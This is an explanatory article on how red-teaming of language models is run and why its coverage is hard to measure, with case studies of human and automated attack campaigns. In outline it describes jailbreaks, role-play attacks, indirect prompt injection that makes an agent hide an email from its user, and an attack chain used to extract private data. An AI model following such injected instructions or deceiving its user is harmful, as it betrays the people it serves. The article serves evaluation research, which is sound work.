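# Coverage limits of red-teaming for language models: hand-written tests, attacker models and gradient search

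## What red-teaming is and what coverage means

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves to find and repair weaknesses. Red-teaming also increasingly produces numbers, which companies and researchers use to argue that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked. How much these numbers can show depends on what share of the model's faults the search has found, which is hard to know.

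### How a chat model learns to refuse

After its initial training on a huge body of text, a language model just continues whatever text it receives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI then teaches models to refuse in two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a request with the written safety policy for its topic and uses the policy to work out an answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers, and the developers train the chat model to produce the remaining answers from the request alone. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a scoring model grades the chat model's answers to many requests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, the score on a safety-related request depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

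In this procedure, the model learns the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from examples, not from a list of forbidden sentences, and that boundary can fall in odd places. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the same technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. It refused the blunter one and answered the other in full. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a safety score for the answer multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however innocent the request looked. In controlled comparisons, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer and the remaining failures less severe.

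A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions conflicting with those of its developer or user, and it is often hidden in material that the model reads. People confuse the two often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no separate channels, and predicts what comes next. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase. For the same reason, a tester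 can never try every phrasing.

### How a test runs

A test has an attacker, a target model and a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup formally. The attacker starts from a harmful request P, such as a request for help building a phishing website, and turns it into a new prompt P′, perhaps by adding text or encoding it. The target model returns a response R. The judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, compares R with the original request P and outputs 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed.

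People can write the attacks by hand. They can also prompt or train another language model to write them in bulk, or use an algorithm to optimise them with the target's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Gradient search needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights. The other methods can work with black-box access, in which the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs. Lin and colleagues treat attacking as a search through possible text, and note that automated search methods scale well but often lack diversity.

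Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes carry straight into the results. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, the judge will on average report

reported rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models on which attacks truly succeed half the time (α = 0.5), and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported success rates can still be 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses on the first model, but catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses on the second.

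### Success rate against coverage

Red-teaming tests usually report an attack success rate. In jailbreak studies, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this is normally the share of attack goals met rather than the share of attacks that work, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. They criticize a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, a 2023 algorithm that uses gradients to find adversarial suffixes, unreadable strings that cause a jailbreak when added to a request. GCG got one response per request, while the new method got 392. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and met 83% of the goals without a jailbreak, though by their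 own account many of the requests were not really harmful. Most of the published jailbreaks that others had tried on that model scored below 60%.

A success rate is meaningless without the number of tries. Even if two testers count in the same way and have a perfect judge, their success rates don't measure coverage, which is the share of a target model's kinds of failure that testing has found.

Suppose a model has ten kinds of weakness, and two attackers each make 1,000 attempts against it. Attacker A succeeds 900 times, always through the same weakness, while attacker B succeeds 200 times, through eight different ones. A has the higher success rate, at 90% to B's 20%, but B has the higher coverage, having found 80% of the weaknesses to A's 10%. If the developer repairs everything an attacker found, nine weaknesses remain after A's work and two after B's. Worse, if the developer uses A again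 to check the repair, A will fail every time and the model will look safe. An attacker model rewarded only for success can easily start repeating one kind of attack as A does, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

The same gap appears in real attacks, though it is smaller. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, a method in which an attacker model rewrites a request over several rounds based on the target's replies. PAIR has three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Against the small open model Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69 of 100 harmful requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88. They also tested a method that teaches the target a letter code and then makes the request in that code. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best of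 36 settings succeeded on 17 requests, and at least one of the 36 succeeded on 43.

Maple and colleagues call the combined figure Union Coverage. Using three sets of instructions triples the number of tries, which may explain part of the gain. On Mistral-7B, the 36 code settings together reached all 100 requests, but the settings that reached most of them left all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" was plain English. Union Coverage also counts requests rather than kinds of failure. Forty-three requests might all exploit the same weakness, in which case coverage of kinds of failure would still be the same as A's.

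### Why nobody can measure coverage directly

The example of A and B works because it assumes there are ten weaknesses. Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so nobody can calculate what share of them red-teaming has found.

Coverage can be measured against a list of threats written in advance. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets six categories of threat, including data theft and deliberate underperformance, and defines coverage as the share of categories in which at least one attack scores above a threshold. Its system reached all six on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Under this definition, a tester can't raise coverage by repeating successes in one category. But it is still easy to reach high coverage without testing much. One success is enough to cover a category, so a single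 trick that worked in all six would give full coverage. Failures that fall outside the six categories aren't counted.

Software testers met this difficulty earlier. They use fuzzers, programs that feed streams of generated inputs to other software in the hope of breaking it, and a fuzzer that has run for a year without finding a flaw has not shown that there is none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a remedy from ecology. A biologist who collects insects in a rainforest will catch the common species many times and miss many rare ones, yet the number of species caught exactly once gives a clue to how many are still out there. The standard Good–Turing estimate, as given in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), is

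estimated sample coverage = 1 − f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen only once. It estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a kind already seen. With k kinds seen so far, the corresponding estimate of the total number is kn/(n − f₁).

Böhme found that estimators of this family worked reasonably well for a fuzzer on six real programs. If two of B's eight kinds of weakness turned up only once among the 200 successes, the estimated sample coverage is 1 − 2/200, or 99%, and the estimated total is 8 × 200/198, or about 8.1 kinds. The true total is ten. For A, who saw one kind 900 times, the estimated coverage is 100% and the estimated total is one. These estimates cover only what the same attacker would find by continuing in the same way, so they miss any weakness that requires a trick the attacker never tries. A more basic obstacle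 is that somebody has to decide when two jailbreaks are of the same kind, whereas Böhme's software tools sort inputs into "species" automatically, for instance by the path each input takes through the program.

### Diversity as a stand-in

Since researchers can't measure coverage, they often measure diversity instead, which is how much the attacks in a set differ from one another. Two measures of diversity are common.

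Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. BLEU is a score that rates a text by the short sequences of words it shares with reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed computing it within a single set: score each text against all the others, then take the average. For a set S of N texts,

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(s, all the texts in S except s).

A high value means that the texts repeat each other. Zhu and colleagues meant it as a warning of mode collapse, but the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions reports that the metric detects mode collapse poorly. This is because texts can repeat an idea in different words. One attack might ask for the next chapter of a novel and another for an actor's lines in a play. They share hardly any words, but both use the same trick of presenting a request as fiction. For this reason, *Evaluating the Evaluation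 of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates diversity of form from diversity of content. It tests metrics on sets of texts in which people always varied the wording but only sometimes varied the content.

The other measure tries to get at content. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts with vectors u and v is

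d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they stand at right angles. The diversity of the set is the average of d over all pairs. Paraphrases score close to 0, so this measure catches much of what Self-BLEU misses. But an embedding reflects the topic of a text as well as its method. The fiction trick applied to fraud, burglary and poisons gives three texts that lie well apart, although a single weakness may explain all three successes. The average also hides structure. Take 100 attacks in two tight clusters of 50, with a distance of 1 between the clusters. The mean distance is about 0.5, the same as for 100 attacks that all lie 0.5 from one another.

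*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that form-based and content-based measures of diversity agree little with each other, and favours the content-based ones. It also warns that a random collection of sentences looks very diverse. In red-teaming, a thousand unrelated harmless questions would score highly on both kinds of measure without exposing any failures, which is a reason to compute diversity over successful attacks only.

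### What a clean result proves

An attack that works settles something, namely that the model has at least this failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable without any statistics. A search that comes back empty proves less, though it does prove something. Suppose each test has the same probability p of exposing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that n clean tests leave plausible, set this chance at 5%:

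(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for them. In red-teaming, the equivalent question is how reliably the judge detects failures. If the judge misses half of all real failures, the bound doubles to about 2%. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which can fail to hold, for instance when an attacker adapts each attempt based on the last.

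An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million requests, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measure the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, since a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on another. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so they can be extrapolated to larger sets. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

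Their method and the 3/n rule both assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. After the developer repairs the one weakness that attacker A exploits, A makes 300 fresh attempts and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, the model's failure rate is below about 1% for attacks drawn the way A draws them. But if attacker B's successes were spread evenly over eight weaknesses, including the repaired one, B still succeeds on 17.5% of attempts.

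## Attacks written by people: Anthropic's 2022 campaign

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published the results of a campaign in which it paid 324 people in the United States to attack its chat models. They wrote 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released for other researchers to study. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues explain how they ran the campaign in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and are frank about its flaws. This makes the campaign a good case for studying what people find and miss when they write attacks by hand.

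### How the campaign worked

Each worker chatted with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and tried to "make the AI behave badly". Anthropic gave workers a few example topics and asked them to be creative, but did not define "harmful". At each turn the assistant offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful response, and gave Anthropic pairs of responses for training a preference model, which scores how harmless a response is. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

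Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

The workers attacked models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to show it how an assistant talks;
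- a prompted model, with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote sixteen responses and showed the worker the two that the preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high scores from the preference model.

Workers didn't know which model they were attacking. They reported success about 35% of the time. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

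### A few people wrote most of the attacks

About 50 workers, or 15% of the workforce, wrote about 80% of the attacks. They averaged roughly 620 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues checked statistically whether differences between workers could explain their main results, and found that they couldn't. This check supports their comparisons between models, but it doesn't improve coverage, because a statistical correction can't add attacks that nobody wrote. The 38,961 attacks also can't be treated as that many independent tests, because most of them reflect the habits of about 50 people.

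Workers were paid by the set whether or not their attacks succeeded, which also rewarded speed. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for some target, beginning with some letter, and changed only the target and the letter. Each variation counted as a new attack, although they all probed much the same weakness. This resembles the mode collapse of an attacker model, and the cause is similar, since the pay didn't depend on trying something new.

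### Judging success

To see whether people agreed on what counted as a success, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the original worker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often pairs of raters agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no, it rose to 0.49. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, they will agree by chance about 54% of the time, and a kappa of 0.49 then means that two raters disagree on almost one attack in four. Leaving out the worker who wrote the attack raised kappa to 0.55 at best, so attackers may judge their own work a little differently from other people.

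Workers also often lacked the knowledge to judge an answer. They needed to know some chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would work. Similarly, they couldn't tell a leaked address from an invented one just by reading it. The data contained a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information, and the researchers looked up some of the addresses that the models had given and found that these appeared to be made up.

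More careful judging still leaves some disagreement. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind campaign in which 225 people held 8,360 adversarial dialogues with a model. Medical professionals judged the medical dialogues, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. When two annotators differed widely, a third read their reasoning and gave another rating. Agreement was still only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, for example about whether a hateful character in a story breaks a rule against hate speech. Some of it was informative, since annotators who belonged to the group under attack found hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders.

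### Two gaps, and why more workers would not simply close them

Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, so they could write programs. Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that exploited this, such as a request for a program to knock a website offline. The instructions could have mentioned code, but the researchers had kept them loose to avoid limiting the attackers' creativity.

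Anthropic's staff found the other gap by testing the models informally. The RLHF model would produce offensive content when they asked it to play a malevolent character. Such role-play attacks need no technical skill, but they were missing from the released data. This may be partly because only about a fifth of the workers' attacks were on RLHF models.

A larger workforce would probably have done little to fill either gap. If none of 324 workers tried an attack on code, the 3/n rule puts the share of such workers who would try one below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Hiring another 324 people from the same pool, with the same instructions, would therefore add at most about three who try it, and perhaps none. The others would write tens of thousands more attacks of the familiar sorts. Weidinger and colleagues likewise object that simply collecting more attacks costs more, and that the extra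 attackers may exploit the same weakness as everyone else. They argue that people with open-ended instructions drift towards whatever is familiar or easy.

They also compared Anthropic's data with their own, with attacks from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and with conversations that real users of a chat model had flagged as bad. They randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each source and grouped them by meaning into twenty clusters, five of which appear here.

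| Theme of the cluster | Anthropic's workers | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Software and image analysis | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All twenty clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

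The three campaigns concentrated their attacks in different areas, and all of them largely missed the two areas where users had flagged the most conversations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because users flag any bad answer, including useless ones, while red-teamers look for harmful ones. The software cluster also includes image analysis, which a text-only campaign can't test. Even so, doubling the number of attacks in any of the campaigns (the first three columns) probably wouldn't reproduce the distribution of user flags (the fourth).

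Better instructions can move people to new areas. For STAR, software assembled each person's instructions from up to five parameters, such as the rule to break, the kind of use to imitate and the demographic group to target. Most of the dialogues were about gender, race and medicine, as the designers intended, and none of those sampled fell in the software cluster. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and concluded that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery". They also rewrote five sets of real instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and gave them to an attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to higher success rates than descriptions in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included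 examples and lower when they defined harm. Because the experiment used a language model as the attacker and measured success rather than coverage, it doesn't show which instructions would make people search most widely. Instructions are also limited to areas somebody has already thought of, so an extra line could have sent Anthropic's workers to look at code only if somebody had considered code beforehand.

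### The 2025 prompt injection challenge

Public competitions attract people who attack models for fun, prizes and reputation. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a 2023 contest in which 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a contest for attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. New target behaviours arrived each week for four weeks, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents and succeeded 62,000 times.

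Later in 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week challenge on indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in material that an agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They built 41 scenarios. The agent uses tools in 18, writes code in 15 and operates a computer through the screen in 8. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack works if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and hides this in its summary to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply concealed the attack.

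The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably somewhat low, because the judges saw only the attempts that participants chose to submit. The share of scenarios broken at least once was much higher, at 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 (13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds) and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

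Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a better attacker with the same information could succeed more often. OpenAI has since tried an automated attacker on the challenge.

As in Anthropic's campaign, a few people did most of the work. The top 50 participants, about 11%, accounted for about 88% of the activity. The researchers also found five clusters of "universal" attacks, near-identical texts that work in at least three scenarios. The largest cluster, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote every attack in it, and the next three clusters also came from one person each, so without those four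 people the challenge might have missed most of its broadest attacks.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This doesn't by itself show that there was much more to find, because attacker A in the earlier example, with only one trick, would produce the same steady rise. Several curves became steeper partway through, possibly because participants had found a good template and were reusing it. To count kinds of attack rather than successes, the researchers had language models label the strategies in each submission and group the labels, then edited the result by hand to get 27 strategies. Success rates for these ranged from 1.6% for emotional manipulation to 4.3% for planting fake reasoning that the agent might take for its own. But an average attempt combined about four strategies, so these rates are weak evidence of which strategy made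 an attempt succeed.

The attacks people find also depend on which model they target, and thousands of successes against an easy model can reveal almost nothing about a harder one. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus.

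### Why testing by hand does not scale

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.54 per attack, and Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Prizes make attempts much cheaper. The injection challenge offered $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. But success was much rarer, so attacker pay came to between four and five dollars per success in both campaigns, though the comparison is rough because they judged success differently.

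Because people repeat attacks, paying for more of them adds less coverage than it seems to. The second thousand attacks cost as much as the first thousand but are more likely to duplicate earlier ones, either because one worker is filling in a template or because many people know the same tricks.

Expertise is a separate problem. A company can hire another hundred crowdworkers in days, but few people can judge whether an answer about weapons chemistry is dangerous, and training more takes time whatever the budget. Covering more languages and cultures takes still more experts, since somebody has to know what counts as harmful in each place.

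The work can also harm the people who do it. Anthropic warned its workers about the content, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk and let reviewers skip a conversation after a preview. In a survey of reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is reassuring, but it is based on 49 voluntary responses from 15 people. Workers should be allowed to avoid disturbing topics, but those topics will then probably get fewer attacks. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common themes in Anthropic's data. Rest breaks also reduce the time available for attacks. To limit mental fatigue, the tutorials in *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) alternate about 15 minutes of attacking with 15 minutes off.

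Finally, models change faster than people can test them again. GPT-5.1 joined the injection challenge only in its second main round. The researchers added Gemini 3 Pro when they reran the collected attacks, and 16% of them worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may be more robust, or the old attacks may just suit it badly, and only new attacks could show which. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target, and it recommends human competitions for that reason.

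Organisers have responded by holding competitions more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the injection challenge between late 2025 and August 2026, and a newer three-week contest against commercial agents that it calls the largest yet. Gray Swan reopened its platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Regular human testing is evidently possible for companies that can pay for it. Still, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 competitions to date and safety results for 78 model releases. One competition can include many models, but a model released between rounds can't be tested in one until the next round.

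### Failures that nobody had listed

The best defense of attacks written by people is that they reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to list. Anthropic's staff discovered role-play attacks this way. When the campaign's reviewers sorted attacks into 20 topics, they often had to choose "Other".

Microsoft's experience supports this reply, although the company could no longer test entirely by hand. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the growing number of products and the widening range of risks. Their team built PyRIT, a software framework that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. People still decided which harms to look for and judged answers that a language model can't reliably judge, such as those on medicine or cybersecurity.

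In one case, the team tested whether a model could run a scam by itself. They wrote a jailbreak that included persuasion techniques, then connected the model to speech software so it could talk with a victim. In another, they played users in distress, such as someone grieving or thinking of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. A search for successful jailbreaks would never find this kind of failure, because the user isn't trying to break anything. In a third, the testers chained several weaknesses. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a system's internal functions, used a prompt injection to produce a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data.

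Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team's work and don't count separately what people and software found, so their cases can't show that an automated attacker would have missed these failures. The cases do show that somebody had to ask the question before any tool could help answer it. Microsoft has since looked for more people who might ask different questions. In July 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an alliance with universities and regional experts to identify emerging risks.

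## A language model as the attacker: DeepMind's 2022 experiment

Anthropic paid its workers more than a dollar per attack, but they repeated themselves. A language model can write questions far more cheaply, so Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used one to attack a chatbot in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had the attacker model write half a million questions, then trained stronger attackers on the ones that worked. The strongest got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) still describes their design as the basic setup for attacker models.

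### The pipeline

The target was a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text. DeepMind turned it into a chatbot by placing a hand-written prompt before each conversation. It had no refusal training, which current chat models receive, so it was probably an easier target than they are. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt.

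Perez and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher as the judge. They used Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which people try to provoke chatbots, with labels for offensive remarks. Given the question and the reply, the judge outputs the probability, q, that the reply is offensive. The researchers counted an attack as successful if q was at least 50%.

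### Four ways to write the questions

In the zero-shot method, the attacker continues a list with the heading of questions to ask someone. The heading doesn't mention anything offensive. The researchers sampled until they had 500,000 different questions, and the judge flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

Some of these may be false alarms. On Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the judge matched the human labels 84.5% of the time. Nobody measured how often it wrongly flags harmless replies to small talk, but a false-positive rate of 3.7% would produce the same result even if the chatbot never said anything offensive. If a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues recommend treating its output as a list of candidates to check.

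The few-shot method starts the list with five of the zero-shot questions, so that the attacker writes more like them without any change to its weights. A question's chance of selection is proportional to e^(q/T), where q is the score of its reply and T is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as one whose reply scored 0.

In the supervised method, the researchers trained the attacker to reproduce the successful zero-shot questions. They used 90% of these questions and made only one training pass, to preserve diversity.

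The reinforcement-learning method starts from the supervised attacker. The attacker writes a question, the target replies, and the judge's score becomes the reward. Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty, which penalizes the attacker for moving away from its starting distribution, because training for reward alone can lead the attacker to repeat a single question. They trained three attackers, with penalty weights α of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

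The table compares all six attackers with hand-written questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Self-BLEU is given here on a scale of 0 to 100, and a higher score means more repetitive wording.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
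| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Among the machine attackers, more success always came with more repetition, but the amount of added repetition varied. The attacker with α = 0.4 had almost four times the zero-shot attacker's success rate per question, with a Self-BLEU score less than ten points higher. Lowering α to 0.35 only doubled the success rate again, but raised Self-BLEU by more than 27 points.

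A method that needed less compute sometimes did just as well. When the researchers used a Gopher attacker with only 7 billion parameters and lowered T to 0.001, few-shot questions got offensive replies 13.4% of the time. This was about the same rate as the attacker with α = 0.4 achieved, but Self-BLEU was only 33.7. However, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive.

Reinforcement learning led the attacker with α = 0.3 to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The zero-shot questions had already exposed this weakness. When the researchers grouped the successful questions into 100 clusters, one cluster was about acting without consequences and included a question about becoming invisible.

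### Why training for reward narrows the attacker

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes question x, and r(x) the average reward for that question. An attacker trained on reward alone maximises

J = Σ p(x) r(x).

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches the largest only when all the probability is on the best question, or on several questions that tie for best. If the best question has a reward of 0.90 and another has 0.89, the optimal attacker never generates the second. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this narrowing isn't a failure of exploration or of the reward. It would happen even if the attacker had tried every possible question and the judge were perfect.

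Even ties tend to break. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. For any two outcomes i and j, the ratio of their probabilities changes during training as

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two attacks work equally well, better than average, and the attacker happens to use one twice as often. That attack gets twice the push, so it pulls further ahead and gets an even larger share of the next push.

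A KL penalty of weight b changes the objective to

J = Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where p₀ is the attacker's starting distribution. The second sum is the KL divergence between p and p₀. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. To find the best p, write r(x) as b ln e^(r(x)/b) and move it inside the logarithm:

J = −b Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / (p₀(x) e^(r(x)/b))].

Now let Z be the sum of p₀(x) e^(r(x)/b) over all questions, and define

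p*(x) = p₀(x) e^(r(x)/b) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* gives

J = b ln Z − b Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p*(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The best attacker is therefore p*, which is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/b). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions.

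To see what this does, suppose an attacker starts with three attack families. Small talk makes up 90% of its questions and succeeds 10% of the time, requests for jokes make up 9% and succeed 30% of the time, and questions about invisibility make up 1% and succeed 90% of the time. If the reward is the success rate, then at b = 0.1 the three weights are

0.90 × e¹ ≈ 2.45, 0.09 × e³ ≈ 1.81 and 0.01 × e⁹ ≈ 81.03.

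Dividing each by their total, 85.28, gives the shares in the last column.

| Attack family | Reward | Starting share | Share at b = 1 | Share at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0.1 | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Jokes | 0.3 | 9% | 11% | 2% |
| Invisibility | 0.9 | 1% | 2% | 95% |

At b = 1 the attacker barely changes, and its overall success rate rises from 13% to 14%. At b = 0.1 the success rate is 86%, and nearly every question is about invisibility. The reward is in an exponent, so modest differences in reward produce huge differences in probability.

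Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if every option starts with a probability above zero, each still has one at the optimum, and concludes that collapse can't happen. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that a weak penalty makes the optimum itself narrow. For red-teaming, GX-Chen and colleagues have the better argument. With b = 0.05 in the example, the probabilities of small talk and jokes both stay above zero, but a run of 1,000 questions has a 94% chance of containing only questions about invisibility.

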